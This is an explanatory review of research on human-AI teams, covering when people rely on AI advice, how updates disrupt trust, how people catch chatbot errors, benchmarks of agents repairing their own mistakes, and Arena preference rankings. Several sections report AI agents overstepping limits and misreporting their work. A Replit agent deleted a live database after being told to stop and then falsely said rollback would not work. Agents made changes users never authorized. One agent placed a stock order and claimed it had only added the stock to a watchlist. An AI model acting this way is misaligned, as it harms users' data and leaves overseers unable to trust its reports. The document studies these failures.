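In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) studied this question with a formal model in which an AI advises a person who makes the final decision. The AI recommends one of two options and states its confidence. The person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the task alone. A right decision adds 1 to the payoff, a wrong one subtracts $\beta$, and solving the task alone subtracts another $\lambda$.

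| | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $1$ | $-\beta$ |
| Solve alone | $1-\lambda$ | $-\beta-\lambda$ |

Let $p$ be the AI's confidence, which the model assumes is accurate, and let $a$ be the chance that the person gets the task right alone. Accepting is worth $p - (1-p)\beta$ on average, and solving is worth $a - (1-a)\beta - \lambda$. A rational person therefore accepts when

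$$p \;\ge\; a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

If a person is always right when working alone, solving a case themselves takes off half a point, and a mistake takes off one point, then the threshold for relying on the AI is 75%. Below 75%, the person ignores the AI, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the result.

A less accurate AI can be more useful if it is highly confident in more cases. Suppose a person gains a point for accepting a right recommendation, loses a point for accepting a wrong one, and averages half a point for each case they solve alone. The first of two systems is 95% sure on 40 cases out of 100 and 70% sure on the rest, which makes it 80% accurate overall. The person accepts the 40 recommendations it is surest of, of which 38 are right and two wrong, and gets 36 points. Solving the other 60 cases alone adds 30, for a total of 66. The second system is 95% sure on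 60 cases and guesses on the other 40, getting half of those right, so it is only 77% accurate. But the person gets 54 points from the 60 recommendations they accept and 20 from solving the rest alone, for a total of 74.

Bansal and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, covering loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained each classifier once in the usual way, for accuracy, and once to maximize the team's expected payoff. On one synthetic dataset, training for team payoff lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the average payoff of actual decisions from 0.593 to 0.654.

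The results on real data were much less encouraging. Expected payoff, which gives credit for the probability that a classifier puts on the right answer, rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight comparisons on real data. On one set of loan data, the retrained classifier had low confidence in every prediction, so the simulated person handled every case and the payoff dropped from 0.575 to 0.5. The algebra proves that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but the experiments, which involved no real people, don't give developers a reliable way to train a better one.

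### How a more accurate update can do harm

The same group tested people in an earlier study, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Online workers played a 150-round game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned a worker 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could also give up a round's reward to get an answer that was certain to be correct.

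The assistant, Marvin, was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule that workers could learn, such as failing on every blue square. Always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. A worker who had learned the rule could earn 3.2 cents a round by accepting the advice except when the rule predicted an error.

Halfway through, some workers got an update that made Marvin 85% accurate. Teams did better if the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed just on small blue squares. But if it added errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, teams did worse than those with no update, because the workers had to learn a new rule.

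A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails gains only 0.2 cents a round from five more points of accuracy. But a worker who has no idea when the new version fails and accepts everything earns 1 cent a round, down from 3.2.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she stops catching the errors. In the cost formula, $e$ has fallen, but $d$ has fallen further.

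They also propose a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained classifiers on more data, accuracy improved but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored updates to individual users, which eased the remaining trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average.

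The game made the rule unusually easy to learn because workers found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may never find out whether the answer was right, and the chatbot's errors are unlikely to follow a rule as simple as "blue squares". An update may therefore make less of what chatbot users know outdated, but only because they were worse at predicting errors to begin with.

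### Do people notice the errors?

The accept-or-solve model assumes that the person can see how confident the AI is, but chatbot users usually have to judge this from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

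Participants rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that the models' explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

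Wording that matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure the answer is B", helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. These were hard questions on specialist subjects. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A user who suspects an error still has to find the right answer, which can make $r$ very large for a hard question.

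Those models are old, and better ones make fewer mistakes, but people won't necessarily notice more of the mistakes that remain. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, on others.

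People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the AI got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they overrode it only 20.2% of the time, close to assistant A's $d$ in the invented example. People with the AI were also more confident than those working alone, although about half the AI's answers were wrong.

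On these figures, people would still do better with the AI than without it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they behaved the same way at every error rate and all mistakes were equally harmful. Their deference becomes a serious problem when an undetected mistake does far more harm than a right answer does good.

How often people override a wrong answer also varies. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The override rate rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from the money and how much from the feedback, and few chatbot users get immediate feedback. ChatBench's users also overrode the weaker model more often than the stronger one.

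Whether people catch a chatbot's errors may also depend on how they work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people using a chatbot with planted errors, such as false admission prices in a Copenhagen trip plan. People who kept more of the errors tended to copy whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute. People who kept fewer often read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot, and edited what they pasted. Some users hesitated and questioned a wrong answer, but accepted it after the chatbot defended it. The study shows a correlation, so making people read the task first might not help.

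Some people work hard to check an AI's answers when a lot is at stake. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) describes Reddit users who asked several chatbots legal questions and made them "argue with each other". In about a fifth of the posts, the user asked other people on Reddit to check the AI's answer. People who ask strangers for a second opinion are probably more careful than most, and the strangers then do part of the checking.

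### Sources, previews and undo

Microsoft's 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction cover most of the terms in the cost formula. Under these guidelines, designers should make correction easy, make clear how well the system works, make unwanted suggestions easy to dismiss, and tell users when the system's abilities change. The last guideline would have helped the doctor whose AI began to fail on elderly patients.

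Sources can make errors easier to notice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They varied whether Theta was right and whether its reply included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table shows what percentage of people's final answers were right.

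| Theta's reply | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. The figures for wrong answers look especially bad because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so many participants may have agreed with Theta's wrong answers because they already believed them.

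With the sources, the share of Theta's errors that people corrected rose by 10 points, but people took about 0.2 minutes longer when Theta was right and 0.5 minutes longer when it was wrong. Using the invented times from earlier, 10 minutes to repair an error and 120 minutes lost to an uncorrected one, the sources would be worth the extra time if the assistant erred on more than about 1.8% of tasks. The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some participants said that a missing source was a warning sign.

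Visible contradictions also helped people notice wrong answers. In one example, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A developer who removed such contradictions without correcting the answers would make the errors harder to catch.

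General warnings are easy to add, but the experiments reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found weak and mixed effects. In one, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, presumably because it gives them a reason to check particular answers, as the blue squares did.

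A preview lets the user catch a mistake before it does harm. If the assistant in the earlier photo example had listed the files before deleting them, the user might have noticed the wrong folder. Programmers have a similar tool called a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds or removes. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that properly reading a diff and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking "approve". *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents choose a form of evidence that suits the task and the user's expertise. For someone who can't read code, that might be a screenshot of the finished web page.

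Undo makes errors quicker to repair and reduces the loss from those discovered late. If an undo button meant that an initially unnoticed error by A lost users 40 minutes instead of 120, A's errors would lose them 1.7 minutes per task, less than B's 2.1, with no change in accuracy or in how many errors users notice at first. Undo can't help once someone has read an email or a patient has taken medicine, so noticing the error early matters most in such cases.

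Easy correction has a similar benefit. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence behind an answer before the answer itself. If the tool has matched an ingredient to the wrong entry in its database, the user can correct the match and regenerate the answer without working out a better prompt. It is still unknown whether this reduces the total work of checking.

More control over a model doesn't always help people notice its errors. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), 18 machine-learning experts could point a bird classifier at different parts of a photo and see whether its answer changed. They correctly judged whether the classifier's original answer was right 73.6% of the time with this control and 72.7% without it. When the classifier repeated a wrong answer after being redirected, the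 experts rejected it only about half the time, perhaps because they took the repetition as confirmation.

### One score for four kinds of reply

All four versions of Theta would get the same score on a correctness benchmark, but people corrected 17% of the errors in one version and 32% in another. The benchmark measures $e$, but $d$, $r$ and $v$ depend on what a person does with the reply, and $L$ depends on what the answer is for. Ahuja's comparison is starker because ranking by accuracy would favor the output that needs twice as much review.

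A benchmark could measure some useful properties without users, such as whether a cited passage exists or whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that this match, called calibration, should become a primary target of evaluation. Calibration would help predict which errors a user could catch better than accuracy alone. But the models Steyvers and colleagues tested already had fairly informative probabilities, and people reading the models' explanations could still barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

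## Can AI agents repair their own mistakes, and how is that scored?

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app with the agent and had told it to stop making changes. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself.

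SaaStr reports that the agent claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". According to a Replit guide quoted by The Stack, however, the rollback covered "any database changes". If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, a repairable loss would have become permanent, so the false statement could have done more damage than the deletion. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the mistake, but it gave a definite answer anyway.

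Replit has since separated test data from live data and given the agent the documentation. According to Replit's current instructions, restoring a backup is still risky because it replaces the present data with the old, and getting the newer data back requires help from support staff.

### What it takes to undo an action

An agent's mistake changes a file, an account or a record immediately, whereas a wrong sentence in a chat usually does no harm until someone acts on it. The agent's later steps then build on that change. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that an early error spreads through both the agent's environment and its context (the text it works from). Their software saves the two together so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again using what it learned. This improved the agent's success rate on long tasks.

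Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. An email sent to the wrong customer fails the third condition, even if the agent deletes its own copy.

Researchers in classical planning call an action reversible if later actions can restore the initial state. *POLAR* (2026) explains that later work treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Waghmare and Sufi use five levels: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further action, such as a refund, can make up for it at a known cost. "Hard to recover" covers repairs that need a person or an outside process, such as Replit's support staff. The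 level also depends on the service. *NaSh* (2025) notes that some services may allow an undo only for a limited time, while others may reverse an action but not the payment for it.

Restoring the old state can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits. A merge that accounted for the later version removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the conflict for a person to resolve. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row. These tests were small and artificial, but they show that restoring the original state doesn't always repair the mistake.

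### What a check of the final state misses

Many agent benchmarks score only the end result. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that in τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests by changing records, a run passes if the final state matches a stored target state. An advantage of this method is that an agent can take any valid route to the goal. It also catches a wrong record if the comparison includes that record and the error remains at the end.

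A check can miss damage if it covers only the records the task was meant to change, or if the harm lies outside the records, as when an agent messages the wrong person. It can also miss damage that someone other than the agent has repaired. After Lemkin restored his database, a check would have found the records in place but no sign that the agent had told him restoring them was impossible.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make changes that the user never authorized. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, this happened in 15.2% of all runs and was almost as common in runs that achieved the goal, at 12.8%. Ambiguous instructions raised the rate, but it was still 8.4% on unambiguous tasks.

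### Starting from the moment after an error

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested whether agents can repair such damage. They started different models from the same point, just after an agent had made a mistake, using mistakes from real attempts at benchmark tasks rather than planted ones.

Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, first attempted 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks. τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, has telecom and banking tasks with a simulated user, BFCL has scripted series of requests, and AppWorld has tasks in personal apps. A program compared 4,568 attempts with the reference solutions and flagged 1,886 suspicious changes. Dokme and colleagues selected 129 of these by a fixed procedure and saved the conversation and the records as they stood right after each error. In one typical error, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone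 line, and the system returns a success message, so nothing alerts the agent.

Twelve models then continued from the saved states, with four levels of help:

- no help
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake
- the location of the mistake, including the exact command
- a repair plan, which describes what the action changed, how to undo it if a way is known, and when to involve the user

The ten open-weight models ran all 129 states, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol ran only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. Each model ran once per state and level of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations.

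Dokme and colleagues score several things separately, which is the main strength of the design.

| Score | What the run must show | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The wrong change is gone at the end | A program that checks the records |
| Protected state | Other important records are intact | A program, plus an LLM judge where a user may have authorized a change |
| Task success | The original task is complete | The original benchmark's grader |
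| Telling the user | The agent told the user about the error, before or after fixing it | An LLM judge |
| Lasting fix | No later action undoes the correction | A program that checks the records along the way |

To recover completely, an agent must correct its mistake, protect the system's state and complete the task. In conversations with a user, it must also achieve what the user wanted, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the error.

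### Fixing the error is only part of the job

The table shows the results in percent of runs.

| Help | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 21 | 16 |
| Notice | 2 | 2 | 21 | 15 |
| Location | 2 | 2 | 27 | 16 |
| Repair plan | 11 | 5 | 43 | 27 |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model by a wide margin, but it failed to complete most recoveries even with a plan. For most models, being told that there was an error, or even which command had caused it, made almost no difference. In the telecom and banking tasks, 11 of the 12 models corrected nothing without a plan. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, whose rate of complete recoveries rose from 21% to 24%, 29% and 34% as it received more help.

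Correcting the error and finishing the task were quite different abilities. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the telecom and banking errors, but none counted as a complete recovery because the user still didn't get what they wanted. The opposite happened in AppWorld, where 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original grader left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

Models struggled to complete a recovery even when they were told how to correct the error. On 18 of the BFCL states, Dokme and colleagues gave ten models the exact commands that would correct it. Compared with an ordinary plan, this raised corrections by 14.4 percentage points but complete recoveries by only 3.3, an increase that could be due to chance.

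The models also differed in whether they told the user about the error. On the telecom and banking errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user in 61% of its runs but corrected nothing. Telling the user still helps, because they can ask a human to fix the problem, but it isn't scored as a recovery.

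Most corrections lasted. In BFCL, models later undid the correction in 13 of the 84 runs where they had corrected the error with a plan. When the researchers' software corrected the error before the model continued, the models undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

### Some errors are final when they happen

A low recovery rate could mean that agents are bad at repairs or that many of the errors can't be repaired. Dokme and colleagues separated these explanations by labeling each error before testing any model. They labeled a fix "demonstrated" if they had carried it out on the saved state, and "proven impossible" if the system's code showed that no available command could produce the right result. Of the 129 errors, 57 had a demonstrated fix, 15 were proven impossible to fix, and the remaining 57, which met neither standard, were labeled "unknown".

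Runs corrected none of the errors in the impossible group and only four in the unknown group. Counting only the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a demonstrated fix doubles GPT-6.1-sol's rate of complete recovery with a plan from 27% to 54%. But 12 of all 57 errors with a demonstrated fix were not corrected by any model at any level of help, so the agents did miss many possible repairs.

In one impossible case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist command at that point, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it from its records. The stored target was a record without that order, so placing the order made the target unreachable.

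Dokme and colleagues followed 30 BFCL attempts step by step to see whether and when correction became impossible. In nine attempts, it became impossible as soon as the agent made the mistake. In 14, it was still possible at the end, and the other seven were unclear. A better repair routine can't help in those nine attempts, so the agent has to check before acting, for example by showing the user a preview.

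However, the label "impossible" is strict here. Many users would be content if the order were canceled before the purchase went through. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, such an error might be compensable, even though the original state can't be restored exactly. An agent that cancels the order and admits the mistake has done everything it can, but it can't get credit for a complete recovery.

### How far the recovery rates apply

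The 16% and 27% come from errors that the researchers chose to cover different kinds and different sizes of model, and every error had to leave a detectable change in the records. The percentages therefore don't show how often agents make mistakes or what share of everyday mistakes they repair. All 129 errors went through the program's screening and an AI scan, and 27 also got an individual review. The users in τ²-bench were simulated, and each model had only one run per state and level of help.

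The results also depend on which 12 models were tested. Ten were open-weight, and the other two came from OpenAI. In a smaller set of repeated runs on 18 telecom errors, GPT-5.5 completed none of 54 recoveries without help, while the newer GPT-6.1-sol completed 20 of 54. Because two models from the same company differed that much, these rates could soon be out of date.

### When the confirmation gets lost

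Some errors come from the connection between the agent and a service. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. If it tries again, the customer pays twice.

Sah and colleagues ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with a fault of this kind, and kept everything else the same. This lets them separate agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't have done the task anyway:

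$$\text{conditional recovery} = \frac{\text{pairs in which both runs succeed}}{\text{pairs in which the normal run succeeds}}.$$

The main study used 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one run with a fault. The normal run succeeded in 2,406 pairs (83.5%), and the run with the fault also succeeded in 1,124 of those (46.7%). The grader checked both the final state and a log of the requests that had changed something, so a duplicate payment counted as a failure.

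The two models in that study were small, but stronger ones had the same problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 81% of normal runs with a simple retry rule, but its conditional recovery was 21%, and it caused duplicates in nearly two thirds of the runs with a fault.

Much of this failure comes from the software around the model, which automatically repeated a failed request up to three times. A standard remedy is to attach a key to each request, so that the server can recognize a repeat and carry out the request only once. With Gemini and a second commercial model, GLM-5.2, conditional recovery rose from 33.2% when only some of the servers could use the keys to 97.2% when all of them could, and the duplicates disappeared. A company worried about double payments may gain more by changing its payment system than by buying a better model.

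Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. With simple retries, the two models recovered 78.4% of the time when the connection failed before anything had changed, compared with 21.5% when it failed after the change. A single recovery score would therefore depend heavily on the test's mix of the two faults. UndoBench also has only 12 tasks, all in simulated business systems, so the exact percentages could change considerably with a different set of tasks.

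Lost confirmations are easier to handle than SecondChance's errors in one respect, because the agent can at least see from a timeout that something may be wrong.

### Fixing the symptom

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied silent errors in agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots. For their benchmark, OS-RecoveryEval (called CUA-Recovery in an earlier version), ten graduate researchers reviewed 619 failed attempts by six models to find the step that caused each failure. Each model then resumed its own failed attempts from up to six points per attempt, ranging from immediately after the mistake to 25 steps later, for a total of 2,250 starting points.

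In one attempt, an agent reviewing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real recurring payments and invented other charges. The invented charges ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. Correcting only the draft, which Hu and colleagues call symptom patching, would leave the memo wrong. When an error had started in a different application from the one open, agents without help went back to that application in only 33% of runs.

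The three strongest models (GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3) together recovered from 18.0% of their starting points without help, about 24% when told that there was an error, and about 37% when told where it was. Knowing the location helped them much more than it helped most models in SecondChance, but their hint also gave the kind of error, and they were stronger than most of those models. GPT-6.1-sol also benefited from knowing the location in the telecom and banking tasks, so where the location didn't help, this may be largely because the models were weak.

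However, knowing where an error started was not enough for agents to recover from it. When given the location, agents across all six models returned to the right application in 93% of the runs where the error had started in another one. Only about one in ten of the runs in which they returned ended in a recovery, roughly the same proportion as without help.

The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. At 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot of the mistake was gone, no model recovered without help. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that losing the screenshot is a major cause of these failures. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak for the best models. The published percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from two of 11 starting points at 20 steps and none of seven at 25. If its true recovery rate had stayed at 18%, it would have scored zero out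 of seven about a quarter of the time.

Training can improve recovery. When Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, its recovery rate without help rose from 0.4% to 10.3%, though it still recovered nothing at 20 steps or later. Training it on ordinary successful runs improved its performance on new tasks but did not change its recovery rate, which fits the SecondChance finding that doing a task and repairing a mistake are separate abilities.

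In the desktop study, each model tried to recover from its own failures, as it would in practice. But GPT 5.5 failed only 27 times, probably on harder tasks than those that weaker models failed, so its recovery rate can't be compared directly with theirs. SecondChance avoids this problem by giving every model the same errors, although most models then have to repair another model's mistakes. The desktop study also counts a recovery only if the whole task succeeds, and it has no user the agent could tell about the mistake.

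### What people want from a repair

Both studies assume that there is a correct end state, but people may disagree about what a good repair is. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked them. They first showed 20 people with programming skills descriptions of harm that an agent had caused, each with two repair plans, and asked which plan was better and why. From the answers they drew up a rubric with eight criteria:

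- how fully the plan deals with the harm
- how well it focuses on the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it prevents the problem from happening again
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it communicates
- whether it respects the user's choices

A larger group then compared 1,130 pairs of plans. In general, people preferred fast, focused repairs to thorough ones. Their priorities changed with the situation. They cared more about communication and the user's choices in mental health support, and more about speed when an agent was routing traffic.

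Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs and agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a real difference in values. That probably explains some of it, since one person may want the system running again in five minutes while another wants to be certain that the fault can't return. But careless or hurried ratings would also produce low agreement. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a week later would help distinguish between these explanations.

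Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to repair harm on a real desktop system. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. The example repair deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains the mistake. Colleagues may already have read the spreadsheet, so a repair can't be scored by whether it fully restores the earlier state. BackBench therefore has people watch two repairs and choose the better one. When a model trained on the earlier judgments chose the agent's plans, people preferred the repairs to those of the same agent without the model about 67% of the time. This shows that people's judgments follow a pattern a model can learn, even though agreement on individual pairs was low.

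### Which parts a program can score

A program can reliably check whether a record has returned to its target value, other records are intact, a request went through twice, or a later action undid the fix. But someone first has to specify the target. Dokme and colleagues could take it from the tasks' reference solutions, but a company's real customer records have none. The test must also include changes other people make later, or the program will pass a repair that erases someone else's work.

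A program can't always determine whether an error can be repaired. Running a successful fix proves that one exists, but Dokme and colleagues could determine whether a repair was possible for only 72 of their 129 errors, even with access to the systems' code. Classifying actions in advance is also difficult. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings in the project's own list of agent tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched the original rating. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count side effects such as an automatic notification to someone outside.

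SecondChance uses an LLM judge to assess whether the agent told the user, and told the truth, because this depends on the meaning of its messages. Two of the researchers checked the judge on ten conversations and agreed with all 60 of its answers, which is encouraging, but ten conversations are too few to reveal an occasional error. A mistaken claim about the system, like the one Lemkin heard, is easier to check because a program can try the rollback.

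The hardest question in scoring recovery is which rule to apply. SecondChance allows an agent to correct an error before telling the user. Dokme and colleagues also calculated the results under a stricter rule, which requires the agent to explain the error and get the user's agreement first. In the repeated telecom runs where GPT-6.1-sol knew the location of the error, it completed 32 of 54 recoveries under the looser rule but only two under the stricter one. When it had a plan that told it to ask, it completed 44 under the looser rule and 43 under the stricter one, so it was able to ask but rarely did so on its own.

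Whether an agent should repair a mistake immediately or ask first depends on what the user could lose from the repair and how much they would mind an extra question. If an agent has switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, most people would want the agent to switch it off immediately and explain afterwards. If the repair would replace a live database with last night's backup, the user needs to decide, because they may be the only one who knows what has changed since. Once someone has chosen either rule, a program can apply it.

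## Can users' ratings replace the answer key?

BackBench has people choose between two results, which could work for almost any request because they don't need an answer key. It also seems a natural way to measure helpfulness, because users know what they were trying to do and the author of a test doesn't.

### From votes to a ranking

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, the voting website that supplied most of Malaviya and colleagues' queries. Visitors type in any prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

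Simply counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also appears in sports rankings. Each AI model gets a rating $R$, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale commonly used for chess, and leaving ties aside,

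$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never matched directly, as long as a chain of other contests connects them. The method assumes that those contests are a fair sample, and that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the standings for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503. The difference is 24 points, so the formula gives

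$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-24/400}} \approx 0.534.$$

People would therefore prefer the top model's reply about 53% of the time. They would prefer it to the reply from Kimi K3, which ranks 22nd with 1,488 points, only 56% of the time. Someone who switched from Kimi K3 to the top model would still prefer Kimi K3's reply in more than four out of ten cases.

A thumbs-up button collects a simpler kind of rating. Users rate one reply without comparing it with another, and only some users bother to click. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for these ratings. Before a release, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Ratings can also serve as a reward signal in training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response is scored using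 the reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Benchmarks often predict what people prefer

Ratings can cover requests that an answer key can't. No key contains the right wedding toast, but the person giving the toast can say which of two drafts they would rather read out. Ordinary people's judgments can also be reasonably reliable. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the original paper on the platform, reports that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

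If benchmarks missed everything users want, their scores would have little to do with people's ratings of models' replies. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two are related. The researchers ran four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 160 benchmarks and sub-tests, including MMLU. Then 2,104 paid raters compared the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair on a seven-point scale.

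Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. Some of the strongest correlations were for parts of MMLU, such as the questions on nutrition and sociology, even though a multiple-choice exam is very different from a chat.

On safety, however, and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human ratings. Ratings for open question answering and language assistance were unrelated to most benchmarks. One language assistance prompt asked for a friendlier version of "I need you to stop parking in my space", and a good answer depends on the neighbor who will receive it.

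The main weakness is the sample of only four models, all from one family and differing mostly in size. Larger models usually do better at nearly everything, so any two measures that rise with size will correlate. For example, the electricity each model used would probably have correlated with people's preferences too. Schaeffer and colleagues also had some success predicting each model's ratings from data on the other three, but they had about 150 benchmark scores per model to work with, and they warn against reading much into the result.

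Still, the study is good evidence that correctness has at least something to do with what users want. A developer who has a small model and one ten times larger can use a cheap benchmark to guess which one people will prefer. Benchmarks may not do the same for two leading models from different companies, which is the choice most buyers face. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, and found "striking ranking reversals relative to static benchmarks". Its tasks included ambiguous instructions and open-ended requests, where an answer key is weakest.

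And if people's ratings are themselves a poor measure of helpfulness, a benchmark that predicts them inherits the problem.

### What else wins votes

Long replies tend to win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured this in 2024 by adding style to the platform's formula. In place of the difference $R_A - R_B$, they used

$$R_A - R_B + \gamma z, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B},$$

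where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two replies and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the votes. Similar terms covered headings, bold type and lists. The program estimates the ratings and the style effects together, so a model no longer gets credit in its rating for votes that its length can explain.

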